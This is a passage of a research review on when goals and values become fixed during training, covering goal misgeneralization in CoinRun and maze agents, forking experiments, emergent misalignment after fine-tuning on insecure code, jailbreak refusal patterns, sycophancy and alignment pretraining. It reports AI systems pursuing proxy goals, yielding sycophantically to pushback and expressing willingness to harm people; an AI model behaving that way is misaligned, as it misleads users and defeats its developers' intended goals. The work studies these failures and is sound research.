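Evidence for the second premise comes mainly from fine-tuned copies of BERT, where a copy's basin partly predicted how it handled unfamiliar sentences. Which of the two clusters a copy belonged to accounted for about 29% of the variance in its scores. Sibling image classifiers in the same basin also still label some pictures differently. Siblings' goals could plausibly differ less, because a goal is coarser than the label of a single picture. An agent that heads for coins does so in thousands of situations, so small differences between siblings might change how it jumps but not its goal. However, the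 BERT experiments tested shortcuts, and goals needn't behave the same way.

The third premise is close to true by definition, since we test for an agent's goal by seeing what it does when candidate goals call for different actions. There is also evidence that agents can pursue goals consistently in unfamiliar situations. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross. They then put the agents in mazes with two objects and counted how often the agents reached each one first. They fitted a score to every object and used the difference between two scores to predict which object the agents would reach first more often. The predictions were correct for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, although nothing in training had rewarded consistent preferences.

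The argument is weakest where the second premise meets the third. Even if basins settle much of a network's unfamiliar behavior, the goal may belong to the rest. Suppose the basin correlates at r₁ with some general measure of unfamiliar behavior, and that measure correlates at r₂ with the goal. The correlation between basin and goal is then at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

When Juneja and colleagues used a BERT copy's exact position relative to the two clusters, and not just its cluster, the correlation with its HANS score had a magnitude of 0.65. If both links had a correlation of 0.65, the correlation between the two ends of the chain could be as low as −0.16, so two fairly strong links can still leave the ends uncorrelated. This is a real possibility because Boglioni and colleagues found that scores on two unfamiliar tests can move in opposite directions.

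Goals could also become fixed early for reasons unrelated to basins, so the conclusion needs its own evidence from agents.

### The agent that learned to go right

An agent shows goal misgeneralization when it keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun levels where the only reward was 10 points for the coin at the right-hand end. In the test levels, they put the coin at a random reachable spot. The trained agents still got past enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

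A raw count of coins can hide this. In the replication described in *CoinRun* (2023), the agent got the coin in 59.1% of levels, but a program that only moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%, just by running into it.

Langosco and colleagues define the phenomenon by comparing two explanations of an agent's path τ through a level. Either the agent was pursuing some reward R, or it was following a program d that has no aim:

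p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R) and p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each reward or program. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward in the new situation, but p_agent is on average larger than p_device. An agent that jumps against a wall forever fails the second condition.

The behavior was consistent across random seeds, so the levels and the architecture probably determined the goal before training began. CoinRun is therefore good evidence that agents can learn the wrong goal, but not that the goal becomes fixed early in a run.

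Small changes to the levels, however, changed the goal that agents learned. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random position in 2% of the training levels, agents went for the coin much more often in the test levels. Shah and colleagues spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, and their agents learned to collect coins anywhere.

Other proxies were more persistent. In a maze where a mouse had to find cheese, Langosco and colleagues first put the cheese in the upper right corner, then placed it within larger and larger regions around that corner. The agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though the corner no longer gave the exact location. In another game, where agents earned rewards for opening chests with keys, they trained with twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was a good policy. When tested with twice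 as many keys as chests, they still tended to collect all the keys before opening the remaining chests, which only delayed the reward.

Which proxy an agent learns also depends on details that don't seem like goals. Agents trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time, so they generalized by color. But Brown and Young's agents relied more on shape.

### How habits limit an agent's experience

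A classifier receives the same training pictures whatever it predicts, so if it uses a bad shortcut, it keeps seeing the counterexamples. An agent in a game, however, learns from the situations its own actions lead to. If it tries an action in 10% of its episodes, 10,000 episodes give it about 1,000 chances to find out what the action is worth. If a habit lowers that share to 0.1%, it gets only about 10 chances.

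Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, worked out a case in which this feedback can permanently keep an agent in a worse habit. The agent first chooses between two branches, S and E. It then has to report two of three hidden numbers, and errors reduce its reward. On branch S, it must report numbers 1 and 3 or numbers 2 and 3. On branch E, it must report 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. The agent's internal code has only two dimensions for the three numbers, so some of their representations must overlap.

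An agent that always chooses S never needs numbers 1 and 2 together, so its best code stores both along the same direction. That code fails on E whenever the task calls for 1 and 2. If E carries a bonus of 0.5, the expected rewards are:

| Code learned from | Reward on S | Reward on E |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 0 | −0.5 |
| E only | −1 | 0.5 |

With the first code, S is the better choice, so the agent keeps choosing S. It never gathers the experience that would give it the second code, which would let it earn 0.5 more.

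Let p be the probability of choosing E, and suppose the code is always the best one for the agent's current experience. Then

dp/dt = p(1 − p)[δ − D(p)],

where δ is the bonus for E and D(p) is how much larger the code's error is on E than on S. D(p) is 1 when p is below about 0.38 and −1 when p is above about 0.62, and it falls steadily in between. With a bonus of 0.5, the bracket is zero at p ≈ 0.44. An agent that starts below this value gives up E entirely, and one that starts above it ends up always choosing E.

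Neural networks behaved much like this in the two-step task. Shi and colleagues trained them with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Of 100 networks that began with a 9.5% chance of choosing E, 96 favored S after training, compared with none of the 100 that began at 86%. Networks with a 64-dimensional code favored E from either starting point.

The pattern disappeared in a longer version of the task, where the agent could exit for a modest reward or try to advance through four stages toward a larger one. Failed attempts used up its time. Shi and colleagues trained 60 networks with the narrow, two-dimensional code, starting with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of advancing. All three groups finished with an average return of about 0.61, compared with 1.67 for wide networks. In every narrow run, exiting at the first stage had become worth more than trying to advance. Ordinary neural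 training therefore did not reproduce the solved model's dependence on the starting policy. The narrow code kept these agents at a poor result from all three starting points, as one would expect under low path dependence.

### Forks with different experience

Shi and colleagues also forked agents in the four-stage task. For each of 20 seeds they trained one narrow and one wide parent for about 4.2 million steps. The parents spent half their simulated games on the ordinary task and half practicing the control skill needed to advance. The children inherited the network, the optimizer state, the state of the game and the random number generator. What differed was where their episodes began. Some children always began at the first stage. Others began equally often at all four stages for 4.2 million steps, then at the first stage for another 4.2 million. For the narrow parents, the researchers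 repeated both conditions with a frozen encoder, the part of the network that turns observations into the code. This gave 120 children, with these average returns:

| Children | First stage throughout | All stages at first | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.47 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| Narrow, encoder frozen | −0.33 | 1.07 | 1.39 |
| Wide | 1.67 | 1.68 | 0.00 |

In the narrow networks, starting at all stages led to a higher return in all 20 pairs, with or without a frozen encoder. A change of experience a third of the way through the run could therefore still alter the outcome. The effect then lasted through 4.2 million steps in which both children faced the same starting conditions, which is evidence for path dependence. Each parent had only one child per condition, so the experiment can't show how far two children would separate through fresh noise alone. But the gains were far larger than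 the uncertainty across seeds, so noise can't explain them.

The details fit the idea that a habit can keep an agent from getting the experience it needs. Narrow children that always began at the first stage became worse than their parents at the control skill for advancing, with the error rising from 0.32 to 0.61. In children that began at all stages, the error fell to 0.22. Much of the benefit of beginning at all stages came from preserving this skill, which the other children lost. Agents also improved with a frozen encoder, so the encoder's code alone did not hold them back.

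Shi and colleagues tried to rescue a narrow agent late, after 8.4 million steps of ordinary training, by giving copies of it extra practice with the number pairs they handled badly. The attempts failed, and the copies still achieved returns of only 0.61 to 0.64. These pilots used a single seed, and they differed from the successful forks in the parent's training and the kind of practice as well as in timing, so they don't establish that 8.4 million steps was too late.

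A test on DoorKey, a public game in which the agent must find a key and open a door, suggests the opposite. Six parents had already trained for 2.1 million steps, and their children trained for only 262,000 more. Letting the children begin some episodes from later points in the game made them succeed more often from the normal start in 11 of 12 comparisons.

None of these forks tested goals the way CoinRun does. Every child had the same reward, and the experimenters measured how much each one earned. A narrow agent that exits early may be doing the best it can with poor control, which is closer to a failure of capability than to a wrong goal. The forks do show how an early goal could persist without any loss barrier, since an agent that has learned to run right would seldom reach a coin in a side passage and learn its value.

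### Goals that change late

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, predict that agents should move from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. They measure performance by regret G, the shortfall from the best possible return. They measure complexity by the local learning coefficient λ, which is low when a large volume of nearby weights does almost as well. After n episodes, an idealized Bayesian learner favors the region of weights with the lowest value of

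F = nG + λ log n.

Regret counts in proportion to n, while complexity counts only in proportion to log n. A simple policy can therefore win at first and lose later. If it has δG more regret than a rival and δλ less complexity, the learner switches at the n* for which

n*/log n* = δλ/δG.

To test the prediction, Elliott and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese on an open 11 × 11 grid. In one set of runs, the cheese was at a random location in 60% of training episodes and in the top left corner in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way. Finally, it learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. Long plateaus separated the changes. Across 25 seeds, the average estimate of λ rose from 28 to 126 to 329.

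Someone who tested the mouse during the second plateau would have found a competent agent with the wrong goal. Elliott and colleagues argue that a change of stage can replace the underlying algorithm, in contrast to the common view that training refines and adds to earlier policies. The corner-seeking goal was temporary. It was also unnecessary, since some runs under another setting went straight from random movement to seeking cheese.

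This late change is compatible with the argument from basins, because an outcome can be fixed before it is visible. If every run forked from an early checkpoint would switch from the corner to the cheese, then the final goal was already fixed at that checkpoint, even though the network was still pursuing the corner. Elliott and colleagues did not fork their runs, so nobody knows whether the switch was already certain on the second plateau. Their result does show that, at least for this mouse, the final goal can't be inferred from the behavior of a half-trained agent.

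The theory's main theorem applies only if no possible episode can earn more than the best expected return, which is true when the game's responses are deterministic. How the idealized learner relates to SGD is still an open problem.

### Proxies that survive to the end

Some agents never make the late switch. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study what happens when few training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share α of levels distinguishes the two goals. A policy that pursues the proxy perfectly falls short of the best possible return by at most 1 on each of those levels and by nothing on the others, so its average shortfall is at most α. If training stops once the agent's average shortfall is within ε, and α is no larger than ε, this policy meets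 the stopping criterion. The paper's theorem therefore shows that training can produce an agent that pursues the proxy, though it doesn't show that this must happen.

In experiments with three grid games, ordinary training often produced agents that pursued the wrong goal. In one game, where the cheese was usually in the corner, agents did so unless at least about 10% of levels had the cheese elsewhere. The threshold was also about 10% in a game with keys and chests, but only 1% in a game where the cheese usually lay on a dish. Training for much longer helped slightly in the dish game.

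The switching formula may explain why training longer helps so little. The corner-seeking and cheese-seeking mice differ in λ by about 203. If pursuing the proxy earns an average of 0.1 less reward per episode, the idealized learner switches after about 20,000 episodes. If levels that distinguish the two goals are ten times rarer, so that the average shortfall is only 0.01, it switches after about 250,000. These figures illustrate the formula and don't predict when a real network would switch.

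A proxy can therefore last to the end of training because there is little evidence against it, even if it never became fixed in the network. Abdel Sadek and colleagues increased that evidence with an adversary that keeps selecting the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible return. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all versions of this method produced agents that pursued the right goal, even when only 1% of the levels available to the adversary distinguished that goal from the proxy. However, these agents trained with the adversary from the start. Testing whether a long-established proxy can still be replaced would require forking a corner-seeking agent late in training and introducing the adversary to only one copy.

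### Copies with a second goal

Brown and Young came closer to applying forking to goals. They trained 12 parent agents for three million steps each, one for every combination of three colors and four shapes, then trained eight copies of each parent for another three million steps on different second objects. The copies still valued features of the first object, even when the second object lacked them. If the two objects shared a feature, the copies came to value it more and learned to value the second object's new feature much less than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the two objects could change the final preferences considerably.

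Brown and Young explain these effects with a model in which each round of training changes an agent's values just enough to make the current object attractive. Here is a simplified version with equally noticeable features. An agent starts with no preferences and trains on a red cross until its values for "red" and "cross" add up to 2, so each becomes 1. It then trains on a black cross. The value of "cross" already contributes 1, so only 1 is missing, and the agent splits it equally between "black" and "cross":

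| Order of training | Red | Black | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then black cross | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Black cross, then red cross | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Whichever color comes first keeps the higher value, although the agent has trained equally on both.

This is better evidence for lasting early goals than CoinRun is, because the copies kept their old values while learning to pursue something else. But it's a mild test, since the new goal was the only object in the second stage of these runs. An agent that still valued red things never encountered one, so it never lost reward by pursuing it.

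## Values and misaligned behavior in language models

Language models are a harder test of early values than Brown and Young's agents were, because a later stage of training can work against what an earlier stage taught. This makes them good for studying when a value, meaning something a model consistently favors in its choices, becomes hard to change.

Few experiments on values and misaligned behavior fork a run. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, gave copies of a pretrained model the same safety training in different orders. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, copied a model partway through pretraining and trained the copies on different text. Two other 2026 experiments, on values taught before fine-tuning, also include pairs of models that share a checkpoint. Studies of emergent misalignment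 examine successive checkpoints or start several runs from one finished model, and research on cognitive biases and sycophancy compares stages of training. Nobody appears to have copied a model while it was learning a value and continued the copies with fresh noise, so it is still unknown when a value becomes fixed.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Chang and colleagues pretrained several models on the same data. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and recorded how often each copy failed to refuse each of a large set of prompts designed to get around refusals. Two copies of the same pretrained model had almost the same pattern of failures, with a correlation of 0.984, compared with 0.811 for models from different pretraining runs.

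If chance differences from pretraining and from safety training are independent and add up, pretraining accounts for (0.984 − 0.811)/(1 − 0.811), or about 92%, of the variation that chance introduced. In that case, this pattern was nearly settled by the time safety training began, at least with respect to the order of the safety training examples. The experiment has only one fork step, so it can't show when during pretraining the pattern settled.

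Lu and colleagues changed the data instead. They copied OLMo-2-1B, a small open language model, after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies on another 500 million tokens each. One copy trained on ordinary web pages, and another on safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those answers. All the copies then received the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, and the same preference training, which teaches a model to favor the better of two answers.

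After fine-tuning, the web and safety copies refused about equally often. The preference training rewarded helpfulness and, as a side effect, reduced refusal by 32 percentage points in the web copy and 24 in the safety copy. Reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task also reduced refusal, by 17 and 6 points respectively. The web copy lost more refusal in both cases even though the two copies had behaved alike, so a test of current behavior can fail to show how well a disposition will survive further training.

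The effect of the safety text was easy to undo. When Lu and colleagues trained a copy of the model on filtered web text and then on safety text, its refusal rate later fell by an average of 21 points. When the safety text came first, the rate fell by 36 points. Training on another 500 million tokens of web text had removed most of the protection.

The effect was also smaller at later forks. When Lu and colleagues forked the model at 49 billion tokens, the safety text preserved about 9 points of refusal, compared with 3 points at 504 billion and half a point at 4 trillion. At the first fork, 50 million tokens were enough for a clear effect. A model that has trained for longer seems to need more text to shift it, although the 3-point figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points across three seeds. The safety copy also refused more harmless requests, so it had kept a general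 tendency to refuse and had not become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

### When misalignment appears during fine-tuning

In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues reported it in 2025. After they trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to express a willingness to harm people when answering ordinary questions, although the training data contained no such statements.

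Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, used checkpoints to track when misalignment appeared during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, with two seeds each. With both seeds, two of the 12 became significantly more misaligned than models fine-tuned on secure code, and three more did so with one seed. At the last checkpoint where misalignment was not yet detectable, the models in these seven runs had learned an average of 93% of the coding task, with individual runs ranging from 75% to 100%.

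Misalignment appeared later than task learning, but not always late in the run. DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, had learned at least 93% of the task by step 8 of 40 with both seeds, and became misaligned after that. On average, the last checkpoint without misalignment came about halfway through fine-tuning.

The order also depended on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 models became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. Bad medical advice shows a disregard for people's safety, which is part of what the alignment test measures, so the task was closer to the broader behavior.

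These checkpoints show when misalignment became visible, but it could have been certain much earlier. Both runs of DeepSeek-V3.1 became misaligned, so the model and the data may have determined the outcome before the first training step. Llama-3.1-70B looks like a better candidate for a fork, since only one of its two seeds led to significant misalignment. But the two effects were 0.99 and 2.06 points on a ten-point scale, and measurement noise might explain much of the difference.

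Stopping early avoided the misalignment in most of these runs while keeping at least 90% of task performance, which is useful to a developer who can choose when to stop. But this result doesn't show that the model would stay aligned if someone resumed training on the same data, and Schreiber and Goldstein's full-length runs suggest that it often wouldn't.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) asked whether a different route through fine-tuning could lead to a better-aligned solution. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with many learning-rate schedules. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, others restarted it or cycled it up and down, and the warm-up lasted from 5 to 80 of about 300 steps. They then looked for a run with both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than another.

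On the largest sets of questions, the biggest such advantage was between about 1.5 and 4 points out of 100. On a set of 24 questions, the advantages had appeared to be 16 or 17 points, which shows how easily a small test can make two runs look different. For this model and dataset, the schedule made little difference after accounting for how well the model had learned the task.

Zhang and colleagues point out that their runs may all have reached the same minimum of the loss, or different minima that all produce misalignment. Measuring the loss barriers between the finished models would help distinguish these cases, because the runs all started from the same weights. If the runs lie in several basins, that would suggest the misaligned behavior was already fixed when the runs began, even though the basin was not.

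### Switching back and forth

If misalignment became fixed once it appeared, it should be hard to train away. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Emergent Mirage* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also tried the opposite cycle, from safe advice to risky and back to safe.

At first the results looked like a strong case of path dependence. Training on risky advice made the model misaligned, and 40 examples of safe advice were enough to reverse most of that. When training on risky advice resumed, the model stayed aligned, as if the safe phase had protected it.

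But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues shortened them to a similar length, the immunity disappeared and the model became misaligned again in the third phase. The apparent commitment had come from a superficial difference between the datasets, so an experimenter who forks a run and trains the branches on different data needs to match the datasets in length and style.

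Rao and colleagues also looked for an internal sign of the switch. Earlier research had reported a sudden turn in the path of the weights around the time misalignment appears. To detect such a turn, they compared the weight changes over the five steps before and after each step t,

cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ),

where vₜ stands for the weights that fine-tuning adds. The value is −1 if the weights keep moving in a straight line and +1 if they reverse. There was a spike near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misalignment, and nothing like it occurred in the later phases. So for now there is no reliable internal marker of the moment when a model becomes misaligned, let alone of when it becomes committed.

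One result suggests that misalignment is easier to prevent than to remove. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), *emergent misalignment* seems to use a direction in the model's internal activity that already represents a kind of character, or persona. Blocking this direction throughout fine-tuning kept broad misalignment at 0% at every checkpoint, but removing it from an already misaligned model eliminated only about a third of the bad behavior. By then, the model may have developed other ways of producing the behavior, though the paper notes that the second intervention may simply have been weaker than the first.

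### Dispositions that come from pretraining

Other dispositions are already present when fine-tuning begins. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with "90% survival" to one with "10% mortality". They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's, with three seeds per combination.

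The resulting models resembled each other more if they shared a pretrained model than if they shared fine-tuning data, and changing the seed altered the scores only a little. Much of the pattern was therefore settled by the end of pretraining. Because the pattern also persisted when the fine-tuning data changed, this is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds alone. However, the fine-tuning method, LoRA, leaves the pretrained weights frozen, which might make it easier for old patterns to survive. Itzhak and colleagues found a similar grouping in versions of Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B fine-tuned with all their weights trainable.

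A sycophantic model changes its answer because the user disagrees, even if the user offers no new evidence. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, measured sycophancy at 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. They wrote a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had already given it, had a user disagree, and checked whether the model changed its answer more often than after a neutral remark.

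In most of these training histories, the average amount of yielding to pushback was already high before post-training (all training after pretraining). In OLMo-3 7B, for example, pushback raised the rate of changed answers by 24 percentage points at the end of the first pretraining stage, and by 59 points 2,000 steps later, after instruction data was added to the training data. Post-training then moved the average up or down, typically by about 11 points.

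The pattern of which questions a model yielded on formed mostly during post-training, and pretraining checkpoints predicted little of it. For Tülu-3 8B, using the checkpoint after the model's own preference training removed 85% of the remaining error in predicting the final pattern. Using a model that someone else had trained from the same base removed only 19%. How much a model yields and which questions it yields on can therefore settle at different stages, even though both belong to one trait.

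Two further checkpoint studies suggest why early behavior can be a poor guide to later behavior. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), internal directions for character traits appeared very early in pretraining, and adding them to the finished assistant's activations still changed its behavior. A model can thus represent a trait early on without being certain to end up with it. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that checkpoints jump between ways of generalizing, such as treating facts about a character as unconnected or as parts of one coherent persona, while scores on common benchmarks stay stable. A checkpoint of OLMo3-32B at 4.5 trillion tokens consistently generalized better than one at 4.9 trillion, so the way the model generalized was still changing late in pretraining.

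### Values taught before fine-tuning

Developers have begun to put text about good AI behavior into pretraining, hoping that the values a model learns early will last. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a model that had seen extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers 9% of the time even after post-training, compared with 34% for a model pretrained on the unfiltered data. But after the same post-training, a model that had seen extra text about badly behaved AI was also less misaligned than the one pretrained on the unfiltered data, so values don't simply carry over from the early text to the finished model.

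Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, compared early and late teaching most directly. They inserted short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, into about 10% of the pretraining documents. One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, and another was trained on the same reflections only during midtraining, the last stage of pretraining. These two models and an ordinary model trained without reflections then received identical post-training.

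The model with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest when it had to choose between values, and it made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The model with late reflections had nearly the same priorities as the ordinary model. These last two models were identical until midtraining, so comparing them is equivalent to forking one training run and changing the data in one branch. By that stage, the reflections were no longer enough to change the model's priorities much.

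That could mean the priorities had become harder to change, but the learning rate also falls during midtraining, which limits how far any text can move the weights. The advantage of starting early grew with scale. On the moral dilemmas, it rose from about 4 percentage points in a model with 1.7 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens to 19 points in one with 3 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens.

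By contrast, late reflections worked at least as well as early ones for building resistance to attempts to get around refusals. This fits Lu and colleagues' finding that safety text had to come last. The benefits of the early values shrank when the post-training data did not match the character in the reflections.

There may be no single best time to introduce safety data during pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) introduced it after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. Starting at 20% or 60% often gave the safest models when they generated text in the ordinary way, but starting at 0% was best with a generation method that steers away from passages the model predicts to be unsafe. An earlier start also meant more safety data in total, so these runs don't isolate the effect of timing.

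A value can also persist simply because later training does little to change it. In *Value Drifts* (2025), fine-tuning on example answers gave models opinions that persisted through preference training. The usual preference datasets pair answers that express similar values, so training on them has little effect on those opinions. When the researchers built pairs of answers with more divergent values, preference training could override the opinions.

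Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, found how little pressure it can take. Their models had to choose ships for trading voyages. During midtraining, some read 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and others read about dispatchers who maximize profit. The models then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. In another version, 164 of those examples, or 2%, favored the motive that the model had not read about. The table shows how often GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, then followed its original motive when the two conflicted:

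| Motive in midtraining | All examples ambiguous | 2% of examples conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Profit | 92% | 46% |

The 2% mattered more than its size suggests because the other 98% of the examples contained no evidence about which motive was right. Even so, 164 examples were enough to change a motive that had seemed firmly established. CoinRun agents responded in much the same way when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of their training levels. The charter model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so asking it about its values would not have revealed the change.

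The effect of reading about the charter also depended on the training method. In a version of Gemma 4, it raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same kind of task without written reasoning.

### Random variation and deliberate change

Chang and colleagues found that a model's pattern of refusals was nearly settled before safety training, while Huang and Cai found that the pattern of yielding formed mostly during post-training. The behaviors are different, which may explain some of the contrast. But the studies also differed in what they varied, since Chang and colleagues' copies saw the same examples in a new order, while Huang and Cai's related models went through different training recipes.

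Forking a run with fresh noise measures a probability, qₖ, that is specific to one training plan, D, so it can be written qₖ(D). If qₖ(D) is 1, every data order leads to the value in question. The probability could still be 0 for another plan, D′, even if D′ differs from D in only a few examples.

A small deliberate change to the training data can be one that random variation would almost never produce. Suppose the people who wrote the dispatcher examples accidentally contradicted the charter in an average of one example per 1,000. They would expect about eight such mistakes among 8,192 examples, and the chance of making 164 or more would be below 1 in 10¹⁴⁰. Repeated random runs would almost certainly never include that case, but someone could deliberately write the 164 examples in an afternoon. Nearly every random run may therefore reach one outcome even if a mild deliberate change would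 lead to another.

Even if hundreds of forked training runs all learn the same value, that result does not bound the chance that a run would learn a different one if it were given new data or a new reward, or if a person tried to change it.

Whether to call such a training process path-dependent is partly a matter of definition. It is not path-dependent if only the paths that chance produces count, because they all end in the same place, but it might be if the paths a developer could choose also count. The developer's change has to be temporary to show this kind of path dependence. If the conflicting examples remain in the data until the end, as they did in the dispatcher experiment, the result shows only that models trained on different data learn different things. Lu and colleagues' result with safety text is better evidence, because the copies had identical training afterward and still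 ended up different.

An experimenter could measure how strongly a model's value resists change by forking a training run at several steps, briefly training the child runs on examples that favor a rival value, and then returning them all to the original data. The smallest dose of rival training that changes the final value in half of the child runs would measure how entrenched the value was at the step where they forked. If that dose rose steeply with later forks, it would mean the value was becoming harder to change.

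Varying the data order and adding deliberately chosen training examples could easily give opposite answers about whether a value is fixed. All the forked runs might learn the same value under every data order, yet a few dozen examples might still change it. That would be a problem for a developer who relies on a good value surviving later fine-tuning, but it would help one who wants to remove a bad value found in every run.
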